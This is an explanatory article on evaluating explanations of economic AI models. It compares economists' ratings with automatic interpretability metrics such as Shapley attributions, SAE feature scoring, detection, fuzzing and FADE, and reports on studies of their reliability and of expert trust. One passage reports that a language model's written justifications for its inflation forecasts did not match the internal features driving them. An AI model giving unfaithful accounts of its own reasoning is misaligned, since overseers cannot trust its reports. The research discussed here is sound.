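# Economists as judges of AI explanations, and whether their judgement can replace automatic interpretability metrics

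## Explanations of economic models and the ways to assess them

An explanation of an AI model is a statement of why the model gave a particular output, or of what some part of the model responds to. Researchers assess explanations mainly with automatic interpretability metrics, which are scores that a computer produces without human raters, and expert ratings, which are scores given by people who know the subject. When the model forecasts inflation, reads central bank statements or reasons about interest rates, the experts are economists. It is still unclear what their ratings measure and whether those ratings could replace the automatic metrics.

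Central banks now face this question in practice. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model of inflation that the European Central Bank (ECB) has used since the end of 2022 when preparing monetary policy. The model is a quantile regression forest, a large collection of decision trees that gives a range of likely outcomes, and it uses 60 economic variables. Economists cannot read the effect of each variable from such a forest as they can from the coefficients of a regression equation. But machine-learning models can be nearly as accurate as economists, so poor accuracy is not a reason to reject them. *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank missed quarterly GDP by 0.22 percentage points on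 average, compared with 0.21 for the bank's own economists.

Once a model forecasts about as well as a central bank's staff, its forecasts enter the policy discussion and someone has to answer for them. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, asks who is accountable when AI shapes the information behind a decision. Whoever it is will need an explanation of the model and a reason to think the explanation is a good one.

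### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 4.0%, against an average of 2.0%. A *feature attribution* divides the two-point gap among the model's inputs: +1.2 points for energy prices, +0.5 for wages and +0.3 for inflation expectations. Economists mostly calculate these numbers with Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors.

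The difficulty that Shapley values address is that inputs interact. Suppose that high energy prices alone would raise the forecast by 1.0 point and wages alone by 0.3, but the two together raise it by 1.7. Energy then adds 1.0 if it enters the calculation before wages and 1.4 if it enters after them. The Shapley value is the average over all orders of entry, here 1.2. Wages add 0.3 or 0.7, on average 0.5. Expectations add 0.3 in any order. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, input $i$ receives

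$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the change in the forecast when the model receives the actual values of the inputs in $S$ and typical values for the rest.

The contributions always add up to the gap between the forecast and the baseline. That is attractive to anyone who must account for a whole forecast, but the individual contributions can still be doubtful. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, point out that when two inputs are correlated, one input's contribution can include part of the other's effect. If households expect more inflation whenever petrol prices rise, some of the 0.3 attributed to expectations may belong to energy.

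The quantity that the method divides among the predictors also matters. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) applies Shapley values to forecast accuracy, using all 32 combinations of five groups of predictors to calculate each group's share of the reduction in error. An attribution of the forecast itself, like the one above, does not show whether wages made the forecast more accurate.

A language model poses a different problem, because its internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that converts this state into a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit is called an SAE feature and usually has a short verbal label. Suppose a language model processes the minutes of a central bank meeting, and a feature labelled "monetary tightening" becomes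 active at the sentences about raising rates. The label is also an explanation, and it may be false. The feature might respond to any mention of interest rates, including cuts, or just to the dry style of official minutes.

A second language model usually writes the labels by summarising the passages that activate a feature most strongly. These labels can be vague. In *SAE-FiRE* (2025), one of the most useful features for predicting company earnings surprises had the label "financial terms and references to wealth or monetary values", which would not tell an economist much.

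In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) chose 46 economic topics in advance, including monetary policy, generated texts on each, and looked for the features that responded. They kept 7,278 of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They then gave the model a newspaper article about a bank that had lost a fund client and was cutting jobs. A question about the stock market activated features for passive investing and equity markets, and a question about employment activated features for human resources. The procedure gives labels that an economist can use, but it assigns every feature it keeps one of the 46 names, whether or not a better name exists.

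Prose explanations look the most familiar to economists. If you ask a chatbot why it forecasts 4% inflation, it will write a paragraph about firms passing on energy costs and wage settlements staying high. This paragraph is harder to check than an attribution or a label because it contains no quantities that must add up and need not refer to anything inside the model.

Chen and colleagues found that the features that contributed to their model's forecasts differed widely from the reasons the model wrote down. For the 2008 financial crisis, it predicted a rise in the three-month Treasury bill rate, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. Its justification cited a flight to safety and left out the central bank's rate cuts. This reasoning is odd, because investors who flee into Treasury bills bid up the price, which lowers the rate. When the researchers strengthened an SAE feature associated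 with quantitative easing, the model predicted a fall instead, and its written justification cited the central bank's response. This is one small model, and the comparison assumes that the SAE labels are accurate, but the result is reason enough not to treat a chatbot's explanation as a record of how it produced a forecast.

The type of model does not determine the type of explanation. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) gave GPT-3.5 questions from a Bank of England household survey, along with an invented respondent's age, income and housing, and recent inflation rates for food, energy and other goods. They treated these pieces of the prompt as inputs and computed Shapley values for the answers. The model was highly sensitive to food inflation, much as households are. The same answer from a language model can therefore be explained by an attribution,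 by SAE features and by a justification the model writes itself, and these three explanations need not agree.

### What central banks want explanations for

*An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting* (Buckmann and Joseph, 2022), a Bank of England paper, gives three reasons why central bank staff want explanations of their models. The first is legitimacy, since decision makers and their audiences want to know which inputs led to a decision. The second is that several models often feed into one decision, so staff have to understand each of them to form a coherent picture. The third is that a model can go wrong because it has picked up a spurious relation in the data, which often only somebody who understands the model will notice.

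*Deep-π*, by Montes-Galdón (2026) of the ECB, addresses a policymaker's question, "why did trend inflation rise?" Trend inflation is the persistent part of inflation, and the standard statistical models can attribute its movements only to an unpredictable shock. *Deep-π* instead uses a neural network to relate the trend to 122 US indicators, and Shapley values to divide each movement among nine groups of indicators. Employment accounts for 41 to 52% of the rise in the current trend after the pandemic. Prices, including energy and commodity prices, contributed at most 0.7 of the roughly five percentage points by which the trends rose.

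Such an answer matters for policy because central banks typically do not react to temporary supply shocks and worry more about persistent demand pressure. However, it does not settle whether supply or demand was responsible. Montes-Galdón warns that employment reflects both labour supply and labour demand.

Communication is another reason. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025) explain that central banks publish forecasts with a narrative meant to anchor the public's expectations, and that a model is unlikely to gain acceptance if its outputs contradict expert knowledge. ECB staff similarly observe in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* that it greatly helps build trust if a model's criteria at least partly reflect what business experts, including economists, already know. The staff also want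 to notice when retraining a model changes its explanation for an unchanged case.

Central banks want explanations that are both plausible (they seem reasonable to a reader) and faithful (they accurately describe what the model computes). These are separate properties, and they conflict when the model has learned something spurious. A faithful explanation of such a model will look wrong to an economist, which is useful because it can reveal the problem. A bank that kept only the explanations its economists liked would discard these warnings along with the nonsense.

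One option is to change the model instead of the explanation method. Buckmann and Potjagailo recommend grouping inputs into economically meaningful blocks and imposing constraints, for instance that stronger demand may never lower the inflation forecast. The model's behaviour then agrees with theory by construction, and they report that such models still predict well. But an economist who approves of the signs in the resulting explanation learns little from them, because the modeller imposed them.

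### Experts, lay people and proxies

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, experts use the explanation in their real work, or a part of it, and the researcher measures the result. For the inflation model, economists might prepare a projection with and without the attribution, while the researcher counts how many faulty inputs they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to compare the result with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

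A *human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. The researcher may show participants two explanations and ask which is better, or give them an explanation and a new input and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

In the running example, if energy prices return to normal while wages and expectations stay the same, an economist who trusts the attribution will subtract 1.2 from 4.0 and predict a forecast of 2.8%. The model forecasts 2.6%, because the extra inflation from the interaction between energy and wages disappears too. The prediction task shows that an attribution can mislead a careful reader about how the model will respond to a change, even when every number in it is correct.

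*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. It takes a formal property, such as how few inputs an explanation uses, as a proxy for quality. Automatic interpretability metrics are of this type, and they are fast and inexpensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated.

Expert ratings only partly fit this scheme. They involve real experts, as the application-grounded level requires, but the experts read and score explanations without using them in a task. A rating is closest to the simple choice between two explanations, with economists in place of lay people. A panel of economists therefore costs about as much per hour as a test on real work, but it does not show whether the explanation helped anyone perform a task.

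Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which proxies suit which real applications, and proposed to find out by filling in a large table of tasks and methods with measured performance. Little of that table has been filled in for economics. No study appears to have compared economists' judgements with automatic metrics on the same explanations, so the evidence has to come from doctors, forecasters, referees, analysts and interpretability researchers.

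### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far a score would stay the same with other raters or on another occasion. *Validity* is how far a score measures what people take it to measure, and it depends on the use. If a bathroom scale shows 73 kilograms five mornings in a row for a person who weighs 70, it is reliable but not valid for measuring their weight. It would still be valid for finding out whether a diet is working.

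The difference matters in the trend inflation model, which Montes-Galdón estimated with two network designs. The forward-looking trend is the version of trend inflation that best predicts inflation over the coming year. One design attributes most of its post-pandemic rise to real activity and employment, and the other attributes it mainly to the surge of money and credit in 2020. Neither design forecast significantly better than the other, and he treats the disagreement as uncertainty about the model.

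A panel of economists who put great weight on the money supply might prefer the second attribution almost unanimously, and do so again a year later. Their ratings would then be highly reliable. But each attribution may accurately describe its own network, in which case the ratings measure what the panel believes about the economy in 2020 and 2021. Knowing those beliefs helps in choosing a narrative the profession will accept, but not in finding out which explanation describes its model better.

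A metric with a fixed formula is almost automatically reliable in this sense, because it gives the same explanation the same number every time, so the doubt is about its validity. When economists give the scores, both reliability and validity are in doubt, and low reliability limits validity. If a score depends mainly on which economist gave it, it cannot track the quality of the explanation very closely, however expert the economist is.

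Studies often express both properties as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores move together. When Chen and colleagues compared their language model's expectations with those of professional forecasters from 2000 to 2021, the correlation was 0.59 for business investment, a fairly strong tendency to rise and fall together. For the Treasury bill rate it was −0.40, so the model's expectations tended to rise when the professionals' fell. However, a correlation doesn't reflect the level of the scores. If one economist scores every explanation exactly one point lower than a colleague does, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

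## What automatic interpretability metrics compute

An automatic metric compares an explanation with something a computer can observe. For a feature attribution, that is the change in the model's output when a researcher removes an input. For the label of an SAE feature, it is usually whether the feature becomes active on texts that fit the label.

### Removing inputs to test an attribution

The attribution of the 4% inflation forecast put energy prices first (+1.2 points), then wages (+0.5) and expectations (+0.3). If that order is faithful, the forecast should change most when a researcher removes energy prices. A *perturbation test* checks this. The model cannot run with a gap in its data, so the researcher removes an input by replacing its value with a typical one.

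As in the earlier prediction task, the forecast falls to 2.6% with normal energy prices, a drop of 1.4 points. Replacing wages too brings it to 2.3%, and replacing all three inputs brings it to the average of 2.0%. The score is the average drop over the three steps, (1.4 + 1.7 + 2.0)/3 = 1.7 points. For inputs removed in the order $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, it is

$$D(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus \pi_1,\dots,\pi_k})\bigr]$$

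where $f(x)$ is the original forecast and the second term is the forecast after the first $k$ replacements. The chance level depends on the case: it is the average score over all possible orders, here 1.42 points. The reverse order scores 1.1.

The score depends only on the order, so an attribution that gave energy 1.9 of the two points would also score 1.7. Even a wrong order can get full marks here, because wages and expectations each add 0.3 once energy prices are normal, so swapping them doesn't change the score.

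A more serious problem for economic models is that their inputs move together. A month with typical energy prices but the wages and expectations of an energy crisis may resemble nothing in the training data. The forecast for such a month can be arbitrary, so a large drop may reflect the odd combination more than the importance of energy. The result also depends on what counts as typical, since average energy prices over the past five years and over the past thirty can differ greatly.

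### Predicting a feature's activity from its label

Automatic metrics for SAE features test how well a language model can predict where a feature is active from a written label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, a second model, the explainer, read 40 short extracts that activated it and wrote a label. A third, the scorer, received only the label and new extracts, and had to predict where the feature was active.

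In *simulation scoring*, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to every token. In "the committee raised rates after lunch", a scorer with the label "monetary tightening" should predict high values for "raised rates" and zero elsewhere. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a$ and the real activations $a$:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\hat a,a)}{\sigma_{\hat a}\,\sigma_a}$$

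A prediction no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. When researchers first used this method in 2023, on the individual neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). Researchers often test the label on a mixture of random extracts and the extracts that activate the feature most strongly, which raises its score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random extracts alone.

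*Detection* is simpler and at least five times cheaper. The scorer reads a whole extract and answers yes or no: does it activate the feature? With $y_m$ for the truth about extract $m$ and $\hat y_m$ for the answer, the score over $M$ extracts is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\hat y_m=y_m]$$

Guessing gives 50% if half the extracts activate the feature. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that helped develop the method, first used 50 activating extracts and 20 others, so a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time. The group therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and other extracts, so that guessing again gives 50%. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses ten extracts of each kind to assess a network designed to be readable. The network's neurons average 0.866, while those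 of a small conventional network average 0.565, just above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

*Fuzzing* tests whether the label identifies the right words. The extracts now have marks around certain tokens, which may or may not be the ones that activated the feature, and the scorer judges whether the marks are correct. Chance is again 50% if half the extracts are marked correctly. A label can score well on fuzzing but badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but so many sentences contain one that the label didn't help it pick out the texts that activated the feature.

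*Embedding scoring* does without a large scorer. A small model converts the label and each extract into lists of numbers, called embeddings, whose similarity $s$ roughly reflects similarity of meaning. The score is the probability that a random activating text $x^+$ is closer to the label $z$ than a random non-activating text $x^-$:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\bigl[s(z,x^+)>s(z,x^-)\bigr]$$

Embedding scoring costs about $50 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, but it works badly for features that concern grammar. For example, one feature responded to words such as "plus", and its label described logical operators and conjunctions. It scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, where chance is 0.5, because a sentence containing "plus" does not resemble a description of conjunctions.

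These metrics are not interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues found that, across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, 0.44 with detection scores and 0.28 with embedding scores.

A low score on any of them can mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer described a clear pattern badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate the two possibilities by dropping the label. In their *intruder detection*, a language model sees four extracts that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. The score is the share of correct choices, and chance is 20%. People can take the same test, and their results rank features much as a strong language model's do. They also propose an embedding version, which measures how much closer an activating text $q$ is to other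 activating texts than to non-activating ones:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(q,x_i^+)-\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(q,x_i^-)\Bigr]$$

They do the corresponding calculation for a non-activating text and compute an AUROC from the results, where chance is again 0.5. The embedding method is fast but crude, because an embedding reflects the whole extract and carries little information about which word activated the feature. Neither method can show whether a label such as "monetary tightening" is right.

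### The choice of comparison texts

Suppose a feature activates when a text reports that a central bank is raising interest rates. A detection test uses ten such texts and ten extracts from other financial news. With the label "monetary tightening", the scorer accepts nine of the ten activating texts and wrongly accepts two of the others, so it scores 85% (17 of 20 correct). With the vague label "economics", it accepts all ten activating texts but also six of the others, and scores 70%.

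If random web pages, such as recipes and football reports, replace the financial news, the scorer accepts none of them with the label "economics" and scores 100%. With "monetary tightening" it still misses one activating text, so it can score at most 95%. The vague label now scores higher, although an economist would learn almost nothing from it.

Random texts are nevertheless the usual choice. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random sample will rarely contain a near miss. EleutherAI describes the same weakness with a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but the error barely lowers its score if few of the comparison texts contain the word. The group suggests taking comparison texts from features that resemble the one being tested. For a feature found in central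 bank minutes, other passages from the same minutes would work.

The test does penalise labels that are too narrow. When the explainer was given only the strongest examples for one feature, it wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a less elegant but more accurate label that also covered "buff" and the television heroine Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93.

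Changing the texts can also change which features appear interpretable. A fixed formula gives the same number only if the texts and models stay fixed too. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied these choices for about 250 features in each of two language models. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores due to stable differences between features, where 1 means perfectly repeatable scores and values near 0 mean almost pure noise. When they drew a new random sample of activating texts, the reliability of detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and that of simulation was slightly below zero. Detection was much more reliable when they reworded the label, at 0.82 and 0.93. The reliability of fuzzing did not exceed 0.35 under any of the changes.

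Average scores hide how much the scores of individual features vary between samples. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, yet the ten best features in one random sample were barely more likely than chance to be among the ten best in another. Some variation between collections is reasonable, since a feature for central bank language has little to respond to in computer code, but that doesn't explain variation between random samples of the same collection. An economist who wants to rely on a particular feature should therefore give little weight to its score from a single sample.

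### Where high scores mislead

Detection takes its activating texts from those on which the feature responded, so it reveals little about texts on which the feature should have responded but did not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They did not give the model a label, so a bad label cannot explain low sensitivity.

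Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Eight responded to none, though for three of these the cause may have been that the new texts began with the relevant words. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the features rather than the texts. Rare features may do worse than these figures suggest, since the researchers excluded features with too few activating texts.

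One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra. If a "monetary policy" feature also failed to activate on text about bond purchases, an economist who used it to measure how much a central bank talks about monetary policy would underestimate this in years of large purchases.

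The second failure concerns *steering*, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes in order to change its output. The quantitative easing experiment with the Treasury bill forecast was a case of this. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their average detection-style scores with how well their features steered. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

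$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering was 0.298. In other words, if you pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better about 65% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's next-word probabilities, the correlation fell to about zero.

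The link may be weak because a label normally describes the texts that activate a feature, while steering depends on what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple pattern and its detection score was only 0.6. An economist who wants to know what a model will forecast if a feature becomes stronger needs to strengthen the feature and check the forecast, whatever the label's score.

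In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took the Pythia family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the original and the randomised models and used fuzzing to score 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the scores were similar, which is a problem for these metrics because the randomised models had learned nothing. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and those scores were close to chance.

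The similarity makes sense because even a random network passes on information about which word it has received, so an SAE can find features that respond to a single word. The features from randomised networks included ones for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". Such features are easy to label and predict. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but the average score did not reflect this difference.

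Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was larger for their smallest models, and they cite earlier work in which the scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones.

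One feature in the trained network had a label that began "Nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business". In all three top examples that Heap and colleagues print, the feature responded to the word "Development" in the name of an economic development fund, authority or corporation. An economist who read only the label might expect the feature to respond to a discussion of productivity growth, but nothing in those examples supports that.

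In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. SAEs with some components fixed at or near random values, and the rest free to adapt, scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. When Paulo and colleagues tested an untrained SAE, its median fuzzing score was 0.55, not far above the 0.51 for randomly assigned labels. The metric can therefore identify a completely useless SAE, but it barely distinguishes a good SAE from one that has learned much less.

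### The four measures of FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with four, so that a researcher can see what is wrong with a label.

*Clarity* starts from the label. A language model writes texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the feature's response to these with its response to random natural texts. If $p$ is the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random one, then

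$$\text{Clarity}=|2p-1|$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 when the two groups separate completely. This would expose the label "economics" in the example above. Texts written from it would deal with trade, taxes and unemployment, and most would leave a feature for rising interest rates inactive. Puri and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" with the label "belt".

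*Responsiveness* uses natural texts. A language model rates each one as clearly expressing, partly expressing or not expressing the concept. The researchers discard the partial cases and apply the same formula to the other two groups.

*Purity* measures whether strong activations occur only on texts about the concept. The researchers sort the rated texts by activation and calculate the average precision,

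$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ texts that express the concept and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts found by that point. If the first, second and fourth of four texts concern monetary tightening and the third is about sport, Purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. Chance is roughly the share of concept texts in the sample, so a value of 0.6 can be good or poor.

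*Faithfulness* is a steering test here, and therefore narrower than faithfulness in the general sense. The researchers strengthen or weaken the feature by various amounts and record how often the model's text then expresses the concept. With $R_0$ for the share when the feature is switched off and $R_{\max}$ for the highest share they achieve,

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

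If 5% of texts mention monetary tightening with the feature off and 24% mention it at the best setting, the score is 0.20. A score of zero means that no setting made the concept appear more often.

The scores often diverge. For an SAE with about 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues generated labels that averaged 0.57 on Clarity, 0.78 on Responsiveness, 0.69 on Purity and 0.17 on Faithfulness. Many of these labels are thus near the right concept but too imprecise for texts generated from them to activate the feature. The researchers also examined an earlier project's labels for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better on Clarity and Responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse on Purity.

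FADE still relies on a language model to decide whether a text expresses a concept. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o considered unrelated to the concept and 79% of those it considered clear examples, but on only 45% of the partial cases. Discarding the partial cases reduces the effect of this disagreement, but they may be the important ones in central bank language. For example, economists could disagree about whether a promise to keep interest rates high for longer, without raising them, counts as monetary tightening.

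## What an expert's rating measures: plausibility, expert alignment and faithfulness

When an economist rates an explanation four out of five, the score alone does not show whether the economist means that it is convincing, that it names the causes an economist would name, or that it is right about the model.

*Plausibility*, or how reasonable an explanation seems, varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis explained in technical terms. A lay person may find the explanation convincing, while a doctor notices that its reasoning is flawed.

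*Expert alignment* is the degree to which an explanation cites the considerations an expert in the field would use. An expert can find an explanation reasonable and still think nobody in the profession would put it that way. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) therefore treats the two as separate questions. Most of the medical experts in the study gave low scores to every type of explanation when asked whether they would use a similar one to describe the case to a colleague.

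*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. It depends only on the explanation and the model, not on whether a reader likes the explanation or whether the economy works that way. It is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that any explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and that the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they use proxies such as perturbation tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

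### Sensible explanations and true ones

Suppose a second attribution of the 4% inflation forecast swaps the contributions of energy prices and wages, so that wages get 1.2 points and energy 0.5. It adds up to the same two points and makes economic sense, and many economists would prefer it in a year of strikes and large pay settlements. But it misrepresents the model, whose forecast falls by 1.4 points if energy prices return to normal and by only 0.7 points, to 3.3%, if wages do.

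The opposite case is an explanation that is true of the model but makes no economic sense. Suppose the model also uses hotel prices, and somebody has entered last month's figure in cents instead of euros. The forecast jumps to 5.5%, and a correct attribution assigns 1.5 points to hotels. No economist would believe that hotels add so much to inflation, so the explanation has very low expert alignment. But it is faithful, and it shows which input contains the error. A panel of economists would rate an attribution far higher if it spread the extra 1.5 points over energy and wages, but that attribution would hide the error.

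### The argument from expertise

The case for asking economists is that they know what drives inflation, and a good explanation of an inflation forecast names those drivers. They should therefore be able to recognise a good explanation, so their approval is evidence that an explanation is good.

This argument works if a good explanation is one that fits the subject. Economists are then the right judges, and their approval is direct evidence of expert alignment. To show faithfulness, the argument must also assume that the model arrives at its forecast the way an economist would. But the bank wanted the explanation in order to find out whether that is true. If the staff already knew, they would hardly need the explanation, and if they merely assume it, they will approve of explanations that match economic theory whether or not the model follows that theory.

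A model that forecasts about as well as a central bank's staff must have picked up something real about inflation, but not necessarily the same things as the staff, so its accuracy gives the premise only limited support. Accuracy does rule out some explanations. A model that responded only to hotel prices, for instance, would probably forecast badly. But economic series move together, so a model can forecast well from wages or from some other series that rises and falls with wages. Montes-Galdón's two networks for trend inflation forecast about equally well but produced different attributions.

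Jacovi and Goldberg take a stricter view. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and that researchers should not use it to test faithfulness. They also object to tests that compare explanations with the correct answers to a task, because an explanation should be just as faithful when the model's prediction is wrong.

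They don't accept better decisions as evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with the model's reasoning.

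Partial knowledge of a model is enough to refute some false explanations, so the claim that people cannot judge faithfulness is a little too strong. For example, an economist who has a list of the model's inputs can reject an explanation that cites import tariffs if tariffs are not on the list. The list does not help with the swapped attribution, which names only inputs that the model uses.

A test is informative only if a false explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this standard to a method that describes a language model's internal state in ordinary prose. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful, so the paper calls for predictions that researchers can check by intervening in the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch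 and Bjerring, 2025) mentions an extreme case from earlier research, in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations even for models that had received no training. An expert could therefore approve an explanation of a model that had learned nothing.

### An experiment with doctors and students

Researchers have to vary faithfulness and expert alignment separately to find out which property experts respond to. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) did this with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. The participants imagined they were advising an organisation on whether to adopt image classifiers. They first classified an image themselves, then saw an explanation of the model's prediction and rated the model on a five-point scale from reject (−2) to recommend (+2).

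Each explanation combined a heat map with an F-score. The heat map highlighted the region of the image that had supposedly mattered to the model, which was either the region an expert would look at (aligned) or an irrelevant one (unaligned). The F-score, a number between 0 and 1, was the measure of the explanation's faithfulness. It is the share of slightly altered versions of the image on which the simple model behind the explanation gives the same or nearly the same output as the real model. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand and chose extreme F-scores, such as 0.05 or 0.95. In each task, participants saw all four combinations of aligned or unaligned heat map and high or low F-score. The researchers told them that every image came from a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

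The participants did three tasks. In the main one, they distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest x-rays, which doctors can do and most students cannot. The other two were controls with butterflies. For the first, the researchers taught only the students to tell male monarchs from females, which made the students the experts. For the second, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species, so the groups should not differ.

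The table gives the average differences in trust. An asterisk marks those that remained statistically significant after correction for the study's 36 tests.

| Participants and task | Aligned minus unaligned, high F-score | Aligned minus unaligned, low F-score | High minus low F-score, aligned | High minus low F-score, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, x-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
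| Students, x-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Taught students, butterfly sexes | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Untaught doctors, butterfly sexes | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| Both groups taught, butterfly species | 1.63* and 1.25* | 1.47* and 0.95* | 0.05 and 0.30 | −0.11 and 0.00 |

Even doctors who saw low F-scores rated the model 1.11 points higher, on a scale spanning four points, when the heat map covered the right part of the lung. An explanation with an F-score of 0.05 describes the model so poorly that the position of its heat map is no reason to trust or distrust the model. One doctor wrote that what mattered was "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which a heat map with such a low F-score cannot show.

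The butterfly tasks suggest this has little to do with medical training. A short lesson on butterfly markings was enough to make computer science students respond to the heat map in the same way. When the same doctors knew nothing about butterfly sexes, they had no significant preference for the aligned heat map.

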